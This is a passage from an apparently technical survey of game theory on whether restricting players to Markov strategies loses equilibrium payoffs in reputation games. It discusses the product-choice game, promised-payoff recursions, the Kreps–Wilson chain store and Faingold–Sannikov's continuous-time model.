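Existence proofs often assume that all players see a random number before each period. Suppose that at some belief the game can continue in two ways, worth 1 and 3 to the firm, but the firm is indifferent in an earlier period only if the continuation is worth 2. Choosing between the two continuations by a fair coin toss gives an expected value of 2. Randomising in this way makes the set of possible continuation payoffs convex, as fixed-point theorems usually require.

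A coin does not help in the packaging game, because the firm needs different continuation payoffs after red and blue even though the belief is 1/2 after both. The coin can give the second buyer any chance of choosing the high-priced product, but a Markov strategy makes that chance the same after either colour, so the firm's continuation payoff is also the same.

Games without a last period are harder still, because the analyst has no final stage to solve first. The repeated calculation that solves the firm's Bellman equation converges because the buyers' behaviour stays fixed, but it may not if the conjecture changes at each step.

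A Markov strategy also has to specify behaviour at infinitely many beliefs. A sequence of strategies can alternate between H and L over narrower and narrower ranges of beliefs. Its natural limit is to play each with probability 1/2, but buyers learn differently when they expect this mixture. In the numerical example, a belief of 0.2 does not move if buyers expect H, and moves to 0.4 or 0.067 if they expect L. If they expect each with probability 1/2, it moves to 0.267 or 0.1. The limit of a sequence of near-equilibria may therefore not be an equilibrium.

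Nowak and Raghavan (1992) proved that discounted stochastic games in which everyone observes the state have a stationary equilibrium with public randomisation, under conditions that include a smoothly spread distribution for the next state, with no single state having positive probability. Beliefs in a reputation game with finitely many signals violate this condition, because only finitely many values can follow the current one. Levy (2013) constructed a discounted stochastic game with a continuum of states and deterministic transitions that has no stationary equilibrium. Neither result settles whether a Markov equilibrium always exists in reputation games, whose transitions also depend on conjectures. In continuous time, Faingold and Sannikov's conditions for a unique Markov equilibrium do ensure existence.

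Tang and colleagues derive their results for finite games with a last period and leave the extension to infinite horizons for future work. They also leave open whether any strategy-dependent summary can guarantee an equilibrium in general.

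## Which equilibrium payoffs are lost by using only Markov strategies?

A Markov equilibrium can give the long-lived player a much lower payoff than other equilibria of the same game. In the product-choice game with observed effort, the loss depends on which commitment type buyers consider possible. Suppose that δ is at least 1/2 and that buyers think the firm is at least as likely to be normal as committed. If the commitment type always shirks, every Markov equilibrium gives a normal firm 1, while a simple non-Markov equilibrium gives it 2. If the commitment type always works, some Markov equilibrium also gives it 2.

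### A firm that may be committed to shirking

Let p be the public belief that the firm is the commitment type, which always plays L. A single H proves that the firm is normal, so p falls to zero and stays there.

At a belief of zero, Markov buyers make the same choice in every period, whatever the firm does. Effort lowers the firm's current payoff by one unit and doesn't raise its later payoffs, so the firm plays L. Buyers expect this and choose l, so the firm earns 1 per period from then on.

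When the belief is still positive, playing H gives the firm a continuation payoff of exactly 1 from the next period. Playing L saves one unit today and gives a continuation payoff of at least 1, because the firm can keep playing L and earn at least 1 every period. L is therefore better at every belief. Buyers understand this and always choose l, so a normal firm's payoff is 1 in every Markov equilibrium, however patient the firm is. Letting strategies also depend on the date would not raise this payoff, because the firm's effort does not affect the date either.

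A trigger strategy does better. The firm plays H and buyers choose h until the first L, after which the firm plays L and buyers choose l forever. No player wants to deviate from this:

- The first buyer expects H with probability 1 − p, so h is a best choice for her if p is at most 1/2.
- After one or more plays of H and no L, buyers know that the firm is normal and expect H, so they choose h.
- As in the Markov equilibrium introduced at the outset, a normal firm earns 2 if it keeps working and 3 − 2δ if it shirks, so it works when δ is at least 1/2.
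- After an L, buyers choose l whatever the firm does, so its best action is L. Buyers expect L, so l is their best choice.

The normal firm earns 2 in an equilibrium that is not Markov, because buyers choose h after two plays of H and l after an H followed by an L, even though the belief is zero in both cases.

If p is above 1/2, nothing can persuade the first buyer to choose h. A normal firm can still work in the first period, earn 0, and follow the trigger strategy with later buyers. Its average discounted payoff is then 2δ, or 1.8 when δ is 0.9. Shirking in the first period would give it 1 forever, so it is willing to work.

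### A firm that may be committed to working

Now let p be the probability that the firm always plays H. This is the setting of the Markov equilibrium introduced at the start, in which a normal firm works while the belief is positive, shirks once it is zero, and earns 2.

The outcome here is the same as with the trigger strategy, but a change in the belief triggers the punishment. An L changes what buyers believe about the firm, so buyers who respond only to the belief can punish the firm for it. When the commitment type always shirks, the first H takes the belief to zero, and a later L cannot change it, so these buyers have no way to punish that L.

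Markov strategies achieve the payoff of 2 here, but the payoff claim still fails because they lose some lower payoffs. Suppose δ is 0.9 and p is 0.2. In one non-Markov equilibrium, a normal firm shirks in the first period, which reveals its type, and then follows the trigger strategy. It earns 1 in the first period and 2 in every later period, or 1.9 on average. If it worked in the first period instead, it would earn 0 from a buyer who expected a normal firm to shirk. Later buyers would be certain that it was committed and would choose h for as long as it worked. The firm would then earn 1.8 on average, so it prefers to shirk and reveal its type.

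No Markov equilibrium gives the firm a payoff of 1.9. If δ is above 1/2 and p is positive, every Markov equilibrium gives it exactly 2. When p is above 1/2, buyers choose h whatever they conjecture about the firm's play, so the firm can earn 2 by always working. Playing L even once would earn it only 3 − 2δ, which is less than 2 when δ is above 1/2, so it works with probability 1.

When p is 1/2 or less, buyers cannot correctly expect a normal firm to shirk with certainty. If they did, a single H would convince them that the firm was committed. The firm would give up one unit today and earn 2 instead of 1 in each later period.

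The remaining possibility is that the normal firm randomises. L saves it one unit today and leads to a continuation payoff of 1, so the continuation payoff after H must be 1/δ. This is less than 2, so the firm cannot be working for certain at the belief that follows H and must be randomising there too. If the buyer chose l at that belief, the firm would earn 1, and if the buyer chose h, it would earn 3 − 2δ. Since 1/δ lies strictly between these payoffs, the buyer must also be randomising, which requires H to have probability 1/2. Another H therefore doubles the belief, and the continuation payoff must again be 1/δ. After a few doublings the belief is at least 1/2. A randomising firm would then make H more likely than not, so the buyer would choose h for certain. This contradicts the requirement that the buyer randomise, so the only equilibrium left is the one in which the firm always works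 at positive beliefs.

### The payoffs available at each belief

In an i.i.d. environment with permanent types and no last period, the game that remains after any public history with belief μ is the same as a new game with prior μ, so the two games have the same equilibria. Let E(μ) be the set of payoffs that a normal firm can get in equilibrium when the belief is μ. This set depends on the past only through μ, but the payoff that the players select from it may depend on the whole history.

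The argument requires a support restriction, meaning that types ruled out by the record stay ruled out. Pęski's *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* (2008) includes such a restriction in its definition of equilibrium.

Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti developed a way to compute such sets for repeated games without unknown types. It splits a payoff into what the firm gets today and a promised payoff w(y), the continuation payoff that the strategies give it after signal y. (Nobody literally makes a promise.) With a belief added, v is in E(μ) exactly when there are action probabilities α for the normal firm, a choice b for the buyer, and promised payoffs w(y) that meet three conditions:

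- b is the buyer's best choice when she expects the commitment type's action with probability μ and otherwise an action drawn from α.
- For every signal y, w(y) is in E(φ(μ, y)), where φ(μ, y) is the belief after y when buyers conjecture α.
- v = maxₐ { (1 − δ)u(a, b) + δ Σ_y ρ(y|a)w(y) }, and α gives positive probability only to actions that attain this maximum.

E appears on both sides, as V does in the Bellman equation, but E assigns a set of numbers to each belief where V assigns only one. E is the largest bounded family of sets that satisfies the conditions.

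Suppose the firm is known to be normal, its effort is observed, and δ is 0.9. We start by allowing any promise between 0 and 3. To earn more than 1 on average, the firm must sometimes sell the high-priced product, and buyers choose it only if H has probability at least 1/2. The firm's payoff from H is at most 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.9, so it cannot earn more than 2.9, and promises above 2.9 are not credible. Repeating the step lowers the upper limit to 2.81, then 2.729, and eventually to 2. The lower limit rises from 0 to 0.1, 0.19 and eventually 1, because the firm can always play L. Repeating the step never removes a payoff from 1 to 2, so E(0) is the interval from 1 to 2.

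The same method gives the full set of payoffs when the commitment type always shirks.

| Belief that the firm always shirks | Markov equilibrium payoffs | All equilibrium payoffs (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Above 0, up to 1/2 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Above 1/2 | 1 | 1 to 1.8 |

A Markov equilibrium assigns to each belief μ a single payoff V(μ) from the set E(μ). The continuation payoff after signal y is therefore V(φ(μ, y)), so two signals that lead to the same belief must give the same continuation payoff. At a belief of zero, H and L both leave the belief at zero, so effort cannot raise the continuation payoff. The trigger strategy gives a continuation payoff of 2 after H and 1 after L. Both are in E(0), but a Markov equilibrium can use only one of them.

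The same difficulty is why the packaging game has no Markov equilibrium. The firm needs a higher promise after blue packaging than after red, but the belief is 1/2 after both, and Markov strategies allow only one promise per belief. In the present game, this restriction leaves only the worst equilibrium.

### Promised payoffs as part of the state

If the belief does not determine the promise, the promise can be added to the state. In *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium Strategies in Infinitely Repeated Incomplete Information Games*, Bergin (1989) studied games in which two long-lived players each have a private type, discount the future and see all past actions. Bergin showed that the sequential equilibria of these games coincide with a family of stationary chains. The state of a chain consists of a probability distribution over types and a list of payoffs. Two functions of the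 state give the players' current behaviour, a third gives the transition to the next state, and none of the three changes with the date.

The recursion for E(μ) shows why the state (μ, v) is enough to obtain every equilibrium payoff in a reputation game. For each belief μ and payoff v in E(μ), we can choose one combination of α, b and w that supports v and use it whenever the state is (μ, v). After signal y, the next state is (φ(μ, y), w(y)), so behaviour depends only on the state. The firm receives v because the payoff still promised after n periods has weight δⁿ, which vanishes as n grows.

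When buyers forgive a lapse after ten periods, as in the earlier example, a player who knows only the belief cannot tell how much punishment remains, but one who also knows the promised payoff can, without counting periods. With k periods of punishment left, including the current one, the firm can expect 1 + δᵏ. When δ is 0.9, the promised payoff is 1.35 at the start of the punishment, 1.53 in the fifth period, and 2 again by the fifteenth.

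The promise rises during the punishment because the firm is receiving less than its average entitlement. If the firm gets u today when its promised payoff is v, its next promise must on average be

v + (1 − δ)(v − u)/δ.

If a firm is promised v = 1.53 and receives u = 1 today, its next promise is 1.59. If it receives more today than it was promised, tomorrow's promise must be lower than today's.

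Promises are just as useful when signals are noisy. Suppose that everyone knows the firm to be normal, that a good signal has probability 0.8 after H and 0.3 after L, and that δ is 0.9. Markov strategies again pay 1, because no signal can change the belief. To make effort worthwhile, the promise after a good signal must exceed the promise after a bad one by at least 0.1/(0.5 × 0.9), or 0.222. If the best possible promise is v, it can stay at v after a good signal and fall to v − 0.222 after a bad one. Then

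v = 0.1 × 2 + 0.9(v − 0.2 × 0.222),

which gives v = 1.6. After a bad signal, the promise falls to 1.378. Buyers can deliver this by choosing l for four periods with probability about 0.6 and for five periods otherwise, using a random number that everyone sees, and then returning to h. Since the firm always works outside these punishments, it loses 0.4 compared with perfect monitoring only because good work sometimes produces bad signals.

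The allowances that Bob used in the game with the hidden number were also promised payoffs. Bergin's later result covers zero-sum games with a differentiable value function, where promised payoffs are redundant because the belief already determines them. In other games, such as the product-choice game, several lists of payoffs may be possible at one belief even without a kink, so the state must include the list.

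Cripps and Thomas (2000), in *Some Asymptotic Results in Discounted Repeated Games of One-Sided Incomplete Information*, summarise Bergin's theorem as showing that perfect Bayesian equilibria must have a Markov property. "Markov" here means Markov in the larger state. The trigger strategy is Markov in this sense because it depends only on the belief and the promise, but it is not Markov in the belief alone. The theorem therefore does not justify considering only strategies that depend on reputation alone.

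### Two long-lived players

The loss can be greater if the uninformed player also stays for the whole game. Once the belief settles on one type, Markov play must repeat an equilibrium of the one-period game against that type. In a prisoners' dilemma, both players would then defect forever. Cripps and Thomas prove a result close to the folk theorem for strategies that need not be Markov. The folk theorem states that patient players in a repeated game with known types can achieve almost any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others can hold him to. In Cripps and Thomas's model, each player knows his own payoffs, only one player's type is uncertain, and both have the same discount factor. If the players are patient enough and one type is likely enough, almost any such payoffs for that type and the uninformed player can be approximated in equilibrium. The result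 assumes that some feasible payoffs give both players more than their minimums.

In *Stationarity and Chaos in Infinitely Repeated Games of Incomplete Information*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) adopted the Markov restriction partly because this set is large. They proposed equilibria in which players behave the same way whenever their beliefs are the same, as a refinement that would give more specific predictions. They did not present the restriction as a simplification of strategies that keeps every payoff.

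Hart (1985), in *Nonzero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, characterised all equilibria of games in which one of two long-lived players has private information and neither discounts the future. Hart (1982), in *Non-Zero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, an earlier version with full proofs, lists the parts of the state, which again combines a belief with payoffs: each informed type's future payoff, the uninformed player's expected future payoff, and the current belief.

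In Hart's characterisation, the belief and the informed player's list of payoffs never change in the same step. When the informed player reveals information by letting her action depend on her type, the belief changes but the list of payoffs does not, because each type must be indifferent between the actions it uses. At other steps, the players choose between future plans without revealing anything, so only the payoffs change.

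The players make such choices by a jointly controlled lottery. Suppose one plan gives a type of the informed player a payoff of 2 and another gives her 1. Each player picks one of two actions with probability 1/2, and they follow the first plan if their choices match and the second if they do not. The type's expected payoff is 1.5 before the lottery and 2 or 1 after it. Neither player can change the odds alone, since a player who always picks the same action still matches the other half the time. The public belief does not change because the informed player randomises in the same way whatever her type.

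The process eventually settles on a plan that reveals no further information and gives each player at least the minimum the other could hold her to. If a player visibly departs from the agreed actions, the other punishes her by holding her to that minimum. Hart proved that a set of payoffs is possible in equilibrium exactly when such a process can start from it.

Players in Hart's model care only about long-run averages, so the payoff in any single period does not matter. A promised payoff must then equal the average of the promises that may follow it. With discounting, those later promises must also compensate for what the players receive today, as in the punishment that ends after ten periods.

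Pęski (2014), in *Repeated games with incomplete information and discounting*, separates changes in beliefs from changes in payoffs to compute equilibrium payoffs for patient players who know their own payoffs. The construction assigns a set of payoffs to each prior. It starts with play that never reveals anything and then alternates between two operations. The first adds an initial stretch of play in which all types act alike, so the belief stays fixed, and the second adds an opening period in which types may act differently, so the belief can move. In the games the theorem covers, every equilibrium payoff can be approximated by an equilibrium that reveals information in only finitely many periods.

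The set of payoffs in these games is typically larger with discounting than without it, even when players are very patient. The theorem does not apply directly to standard reputation models. It requires a range of possible payoffs for every type, but a commitment type modeled as a player who prefers its fixed action can always secure its highest payoff by taking that action. Pęski notes that a small change in the type's payoffs may restore the condition.

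### Summaries that preserve every payoff

Bergin's state keeps all equilibrium payoffs, but an analyst cannot compute it from the record without knowing the equilibrium. Tang and colleagues ask which strategy-independent summaries preserve every payoff. Their condition is unilaterally sufficient information. Let hⁱ be player i's full history, kⁱ his summary of it, h⁻ⁱ the other players' histories and x the hidden state. The summary is unilaterally sufficient if, whatever strategies the players use,

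P(x, hⁱ, h⁻ⁱ | kⁱ) = F(hⁱ | kⁱ) × Φ(x, h⁻ⁱ | kⁱ),

where F does not depend on the other players' strategies and Φ does not depend on player i's own. (If the histories have parts in common, the equation treats them as separate lists, and any combination that disagrees on the common part has probability zero.) The condition has two parts:

- Given the summary, the details that it leaves out contain no further evidence about the other players' strategies.
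- The summary predicts the hidden state and the other players' full histories as well as player i's own full history does.

Mutually sufficient information, which guarantees existence, only has to be enough for a player when the other players also rely on their summaries. Unilaterally sufficient information must be enough even when the others use every detail of the past.

Tang and colleagues prove that if each player's summary is unilaterally sufficient, equilibria in which players use only their summaries have the same set of payoffs as all equilibria. This holds for sequential equilibria and for Bayes–Nash equilibria, which require only that no player can gain by changing his whole strategy before play begins. The theorem covers finite games with a last period.

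The proof replaces one player's strategy at a time with its average over the details left out of the summary, as in the Policy Equivalence Lemma. Those details were useful to the player only as a source of private randomness. The averaging weights, F, do not depend on what the other players do, so each of the others gets the same payoff as before from every strategy available to them. The profile therefore remains an equilibrium.

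A two-stage example by Tang and colleagues shows how much a punisher's memory can matter. Alice may take one unit from Bob. Bob sees what she does, then raises or lowers her payoff by 1 without affecting his own. If he ignores what she did, she always takes the unit, and he ends up with −1. If he remembers, he can raise her payoff when she leaves the unit and lower it when she takes it. She then earns 1 by leaving it and 0 by taking it, so she leaves it, and Bob ends up with 0.

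An empty summary is mutually sufficient for Bob when Alice keeps her own full history, since nothing he remembers affects his payoff in the second stage. It is not unilaterally sufficient, because the probability that Alice took the unit depends on her strategy. Although remembering whether she took it doesn't help Bob in the second stage, he needs that memory to deter her in the first.

The public belief fails the condition for the same reason. In the game where the firm may be a type that always shirks, the belief is zero whether H is followed by H or by L. Given that belief, the probability of each record depends on the firm's strategy. Buyers who keep only the belief lose the evidence they need to punish a lapse.

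The second part of the condition is even harder to satisfy in a game with a public record. Every player's full history contains the record, so it predicts that part of the other players' histories perfectly. A unilaterally sufficient summary must predict it perfectly too, and must therefore contain the whole public record. This means the belief fails the condition unless it happens to identify the record exactly. Tang and colleagues note that the condition generally fails even for beliefs that do not depend on strategies, and for Maskin and Tirole's payoff-relevant states.

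Private information is easier to discard. Tang and colleagues give an example in which each player has a private state that changes over time, and everyone sees all actions and a noisy signal of each state. The shocks to states and signals are independent across players. A player who remembers the public record and his current state can forget his past private states, because they do not help him predict anything that matters now or later. Similarly, in a reputation game with a last period, a firm can forget its past effort as long as it remembers what buyers have seen.

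## When is every equilibrium payoff, or every equilibrium, Markov?

Restricting players to Markov strategies excludes some equilibrium payoffs when several continuation payoffs are possible at the same belief and players use the record to choose among them. Every equilibrium payoff is Markov if the game allows only one continuation payoff at each belief, which can result from a known last period or from a signal that consists of continuous noise. Dalkıran and Yüksel claim that Markov equilibria attain every equilibrium payoff even without either feature, but their argument relies on an unusual notion of equilibrium.

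### A chain store with a known last entrant

In Kreps and Wilson's chain-store game, an incumbent meets a fixed number of entrants one at a time. If an entrant comes in, a weak incumbent prefers to acquiesce and a strong one prefers to fight. The weak incumbent is the normal type, and p is the public belief that the incumbent is strong. Nobody discounts the future, and everyone sees all past moves.

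| | Entrant's payoff | Weak incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | a |
| Entrant comes in, incumbent acquiesces | b | 0 |
| Entrant comes in, incumbent fights | b − 1 | −1 |

Here b is between 0 and 1, and a is greater than 1. Entering gives an entrant b minus the probability of a fight, so she enters when that probability is below b.

Let n be the number of entrants left, including the current one. Kreps and Wilson found an equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on p and n:

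- The entrant stays out if p is above bⁿ and enters if p is below bⁿ. If the two are equal, she stays out with probability 1/a.
- A strong incumbent always fights.
- A weak incumbent acquiesces to the last entrant. Against earlier ones it fights for certain if p is at least bⁿ⁻¹, and otherwise with probability (1 − bⁿ⁻¹)p / [(1 − p)bⁿ⁻¹].

An incumbent that acquiesces reveals that it is weak, and the belief falls to zero. When a weak incumbent randomises according to the formula, a fight raises the belief to exactly bⁿ⁻¹, which makes the next entrant indifferent.

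Suppose that b is 1/2, a is 2, p is 0.1 and three entrants are left. Since p is below the threshold b³ = 0.125, the entrant comes in. A weak incumbent fights with probability (0.75 × 0.1)/(0.9 × 0.25), or 1/3. The overall probability of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9/3 = 0.4, so the entrant's expected payoff from entering is 0.1. A fight raises the belief to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which is the next entrant's threshold, and she stays out with probability 1/2. Fighting lowers a weak incumbent's payoff by 1 now and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 1/2 × 2 = 1, so it is indifferent between fighting and acquiescing, which is worth 0.

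With four or more entrants left, the threshold is at most 0.0625 and the entrant stays out. Even a belief of 0.001 deters entry when at least ten entrants are left.

Players can make little use of the rest of the record. Once everyone knows that the incumbent is weak, Selten's backward induction from the last entrant leaves only entry and acquiescence, so players cannot punish or reward earlier play. At a threshold belief the entrant is indifferent, and the game could continue in several ways. But if a weak incumbent has just randomised between fighting and acquiescing, its expected payoff from the rest of the game after a fight must be exactly 1, which determines how the game continues.

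Kreps and Wilson prove that every sequential equilibrium has this behaviour along the path of play if the prior does not equal bⁿ for any n that occurs in the game and the entrants' beliefs are plausible. Beliefs are plausible if replacing some acquiescences in the record with fights never makes entrants think the incumbent less likely to be strong.

They show what can happen without plausible beliefs in a game with two entrants, b equal to 1/2 and a prior of 2/3 that the incumbent is strong. Both types of incumbent acquiesce to the first entrant. The second entrant stays out after an acquiescence but enters after a fight, because she would take a fight as evidence of weakness and lower her belief that the incumbent is strong to 1/4. Bayes' rule allows this belief because a fight has probability zero in this equilibrium. The equilibrium is Markov, so the plausibility condition also rules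 out some Markov equilibria.

The theorem does not cover behaviour after unexpected moves. If an incumbent that has revealed its weakness then fights, entrants may ignore this or raise their belief again, and either response can be part of an equilibrium. The payoff claim therefore holds under the two conditions, but the uniqueness claim holds only along the path of play.

### When deterring one entrant is not enough

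The result requires a > 1, so that deterring one entrant can make up for the loss from a fight. Kreps and Wilson note that if a < 1, entrants must also look at the last j rounds, where j is the smallest whole number with ja > 1.

A game with four entrants, a = 0.6, b = 1/2 and a prior of 0.1 shows why. Assume again that a strong incumbent always fights. A weak incumbent acquiesces to the last two entrants, since fighting could deter at most one more entrant, for a gain of 0.6. Each of these entrants is therefore indifferent when the belief is 1/2.

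A weak incumbent has to randomise against the first entrant. If it always acquiesced, a fight would convince everyone that it was strong and deter the other three entrants, which is worth 1.8. If it always fought, a fight would leave the belief at 0.1 and deter nobody. For the incumbent to be willing to randomise, the continuation after a fight must be worth exactly 1. A belief below 1/2 is worth at most 0.6 and a belief above 1/2 is worth 1.8, so the fight must raise the belief to exactly 1/2.

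At that belief, the incumbent would certainly fight the second entrant, so she stays out and the incumbent gains 0.6. The game against the last two entrants must then be worth 0.4 to the incumbent. But if the second entrant did enter, the incumbent would fight only if that same game, at the same belief of 1/2, were worth at least 1. As in the packaging game, the continuation would need two different values at the same belief. The last two entrants would therefore have to know whether the latest fight was one round ago or two, so no Markov equilibrium exists, even if strategies may depend on the date.

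Discounting has a similar effect. Kreps and Wilson find that the equilibrium keeps its form if the discount factor is above 1/a, although the entrants randomise with different probabilities. If the discount factor is below 1/(a + 1), a weak incumbent acquiesces at the first entry, because the loss from fighting would exceed the discounted gain from deterring every later entrant.

The equilibrium does not change if one entrant plays all the rounds. If her payoffs are private too, the state must also include a belief about whether she gains even when the incumbent fights. Kreps and Wilson describe an equilibrium of this game in which each side, if weak, randomises between giving in and holding out for another round. Both reputations rise as the contest continues.

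### Reputation in continuous time

Backward induction can't be used in a game without a last period. Faingold and Sannikov instead obtain uniqueness by letting players act and observe signals continuously. In their model, a long-lived player faces a large population of customers, each too small to affect the public record, so customers care only about the present, as short-lived players do.

Let a be the firm's action and b the customers' average action. The public signal X changes according to

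dX = m(a, b)dt + σ(b)dZ,

where m is the average rate of change and σ is the size of the noise. Z is a Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose changes over separate intervals are independent and normally distributed. One commitment type always plays a*, and p is its probability. If customers conjecture that a normal firm plays a, Bayes' rule gives

dp = γ(dX − m̄dt)/σ(b), with γ = p(1 − p)[m(a*, b) − m(a, b)]/σ(b).

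Here m̄ is the change customers expect on average, pm(a*, b) + (1 − p)m(a, b). The belief therefore responds to the surprise in the signal, more strongly when the two types behave more differently and not at all when customers expect the same signals from both.

Customers expect no change in the belief on average. A normal firm that behaves as they conjecture expects it to fall at the rate γ²/(1 − p). Let U(p) be the firm's payoff, r its discount rate and g(a, b) its current payoff. Equating r(U − g) with the expected rate of change in U gives

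r(U − g) = −γ²U′/(1 − p) + γ²U″/2.

The first term on the right comes from the expected fall in the belief, and the second from the effect of random movements on a curved function. Rearranging gives Faingold and Sannikov's equation,

U″(p) = 2U′(p)/(1 − p) + 2r[U(p) − g(a, b)]/γ².

The slope of U also determines the firm's incentive to work. If the firm secretly takes an action a′, the signal changes at the rate m(a′, b), but customers still interpret the signal using their conjecture a. The firm therefore chooses a′ to maximise rg(a′, b) + U′(p)γm(a′, b)/σ(b), where γ depends on a, not a′. In equilibrium, the best a′ must equal a.

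In their main example, a service provider chooses an investment a between 0 and 1, and customers choose a usage level b between 0 and 3. The provider's current payoff is b − a. The signal has m = a(4 − b) and σ = 4 − b. In the one-period game, the provider invests nothing, nobody uses the service, and the provider earns 0. If the provider could commit to investing 1, customers would choose 3 and it would earn 2.

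If the commitment type always invests 1, a normal provider invests 1 − r/[p(1 − p)U′(p)] when this is positive, and nothing otherwise. With r = 0.1, p = 0.4 and U′(p) = 2, it would invest 1 − 0.1/0.48, or about 0.79. Customers would expect an average investment of 0.875 and choose a usage of 4 − 1/0.875, or about 2.86.

As in the product-choice game with noisy signals, a normal provider never imitates the commitment type perfectly, because signals would then carry no information about its type. Its equilibrium payoff at any positive belief still approaches 2 as r approaches zero.

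### Why the equilibrium is unique

Faingold and Sannikov use two conditions. The first is that when everyone knows the firm is normal, no static equilibrium produces the same average signal as the commitment action would. The second concerns a one-period game in which the firm's payoff includes an extra reward for improving its reputation. For every belief and every size of this reward, the game must have exactly one equilibrium, in which all customers choose the same action, and that equilibrium must change at a bounded rate as the belief and the reward change.

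Under these conditions, each prior has exactly one public sequential equilibrium, and it is Markov. The firm's payoff is the only bounded solution of the equation for U, and it approaches the static equilibrium payoff as p approaches 0 or 1.

The proof compares the firm's continuation payoff W in an arbitrary equilibrium with U(p). Suppose W is larger, and let D = W − U(p). If D does not respond to the signal, the signal affects W only through the belief. The firm and its customers then have the same incentives as in the Markov equilibrium and, by the second condition, take the same actions, so D grows at the rate r. If D does respond to the signal, random movements can push it higher. In both cases D would exceed any bound with positive probability, which is impossible because payoffs are bounded. The same argument rules out a W below U(p).

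Reputation does not last in these games. Under the first condition, if the firm is normal, the belief that it is committed converges to zero, so play eventually approaches the static equilibrium.

If the first condition fails but the second holds, the only equilibrium repeats the static one and the belief never changes. If the second condition fails, there may be many equilibria. In one of Faingold and Sannikov's examples, a service is more valuable to each customer when others use it. When customers expect enough investment, both full use and no use are possible. The equilibrium payoffs at each belief form an interval. Its lower end is always 0 because customers may never use the service. Its upper end is positive at high beliefs.

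There may also be no equilibrium at all when the second condition fails, according to Faingold and Sannikov's *Supplement to "Reputation in Continuous-Time Games"* (2011). They restore a Markov equilibrium, under the first condition and a further one, by letting players observe a public random number at every instant. Public randomisation helps here, though it did not in the packaging game, because the problem is to find a U with the right curvature at each belief, and averaging over random outcomes makes every curvature between two possible ones available. They include the equation for U in their definition of this equilibrium and justify it informally.

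### Why trigger strategies stop working

If everyone knows that the firm is normal, every public equilibrium in Faingold and Sannikov's model has the same payoff as an equilibrium in which the players play a static equilibrium after every history. The service provider then earns 0 however patient it is. In discrete time, the trigger strategies of the previous section give a patient firm more than its static payoff.

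Under a trigger strategy, customers punish the firm after bad signals, so they sometimes punish a firm that worked. The firm loses more from these mistakes as periods get shorter. Suppose that over a unit of time, shirking saves the firm 1 and lowers the average change in the signal by 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A punishment costs the firm 10. At the end of each period, customers punish the firm if the signal's change fell below a cutoff just strict enough to deter shirking.

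| Length of a period | Chance of punishing a firm that worked, each period | Expected loss per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.28% | 2.8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.026% | 26 |

In a period of length Δ, shirking saves the firm Δ and lowers the average signal by Δ, but the noise has a standard deviation of √Δ, so the signal becomes very weak evidence of shirking as Δ shrinks. The chance of a mistaken punishment in each period falls roughly in proportion to √Δ, while the number of periods per unit of time rises in proportion to 1/Δ. The expected loss from mistaken punishments therefore eventually exceeds anything the firm could gain from its customers' trust.

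Rewards for good signals would offset this loss, but the firm cannot be rewarded when it already has its highest equilibrium payoff. To motivate effort, its continuation payoff would have to rise after good news and fall after bad news, and any rise would take it above the maximum. The firm must therefore play a static best reply when its payoff is highest, so that payoff cannot exceed the best static one.

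With a commitment type, good news can raise customers' belief p that the firm is committed, and the firm's payoff with it, so the firm has an incentive to generate good news. This incentive vanishes only when the belief is at an extreme. At p = 1, for example, customers are certain that the firm is committed and no longer learn anything.

### Poisson signals and several commitment types

Faingold and Sannikov also study variations with several commitment types and with Poisson signals, which are separate events at random times. Uniqueness can fail if these events are bad news.

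In a continuous-time version of the product-choice game, payoffs are rates and the discount rate r is 0.1. Breakdowns occur at a rate of 0.1 if the firm works and 0.6 if it shirks, and the prior probability of a commitment type that always shirks is at most 1/2. The firm works and buyers choose the high-priced product until the first breakdown, after which the firm shirks and buyers choose the low-priced product forever. The firm earns (0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1)/(0.1 + 0.1) = 1.5. Before the first breakdown, shirking raises its current payoff by 1, or 0.1 per unit of time after weighting by r. It also raises the breakdown rate by 0.5, and a breakdown lowers the firm's payoff by 0.5, so the expected loss is 0.25 per unit of time. The firm works because this loss exceeds the gain.

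In another equilibrium, the firm always shirks, buyers always choose the low-priced product, and the payoff is 1. The trigger strategy remains an equilibrium because a firm that shirks is six times as likely to have a breakdown, however quickly buyers respond to breakdowns.

Good news is less useful. Suppose that effort makes breakthroughs more frequent and that everyone knows the firm is normal. When the firm is already at its highest payoff, buyers cannot reward it for a breakthrough. They could punish it when no breakthrough occurs, but a breakthrough is unlikely in a very short period even if the firm works, so they would punish it almost all the time.

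With several commitment types, the state is a list of beliefs. If type i produces an average signal of mᵢ, its probability pᵢ changes by pᵢ(mᵢ − m̄)/σ times the surprise in the signal, measured in units of noise. U then depends on several variables and satisfies a partial differential equation. The comparison between W and U still rules out other equilibria if the equation has a smooth solution and the one-period game with a reputational reward always has a unique equilibrium. A smooth solution is harder to guarantee because, at any moment, a single noisy signal can move the beliefs only along one line.

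### States other than beliefs

*Stochastic Games in Continuous Time* (Bohren, 2014) extends the approach to games in which everyone knows the long-lived player's preferences but actions have lasting effects. For example, a firm's product quality may depend on its past investment as well as its current effort. Everyone observes the state, which changes with the firm's actions and Brownian noise. Unlike a belief about the firm's type, the state does not depend on what customers conjecture about the firm.

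Bohren gives conditions under which Markov equilibria exist, and shows that the payoffs of perfect public equilibria form the convex hull of the Markov payoffs. If the lowest Markov payoff is 1 and the highest is 3, the public equilibrium payoffs are exactly the numbers from 1 to 3. Some of these may not be Markov payoffs, because there may be no Markov equilibrium with a payoff of, say, 2. Players can still achieve the missing payoffs by using a public coin toss before the game to select one of two Markov equilibria. Bohren (2024), in *Persistence in a dynamic moral hazard game*, states the same convex hull result.

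Under further conditions, the only perfect public equilibrium is Markov. The firm can earn more than its static payoff in these games because its effort changes the state. The resulting incentives can be permanent, while reputational incentives fade as customers learn the firm's type.

### Dalkıran and Yüksel's payoff equivalence

Dalkıran and Yüksel work in discrete time and allow games without a last period. They state that the long-lived player's perfect Bayesian and Markov equilibrium payoffs coincide under two assumptions. The first is that information is nested, as in their result on private records. The second is that the opponents either are never indifferent between actions or always break ties in the long-lived player's favour.

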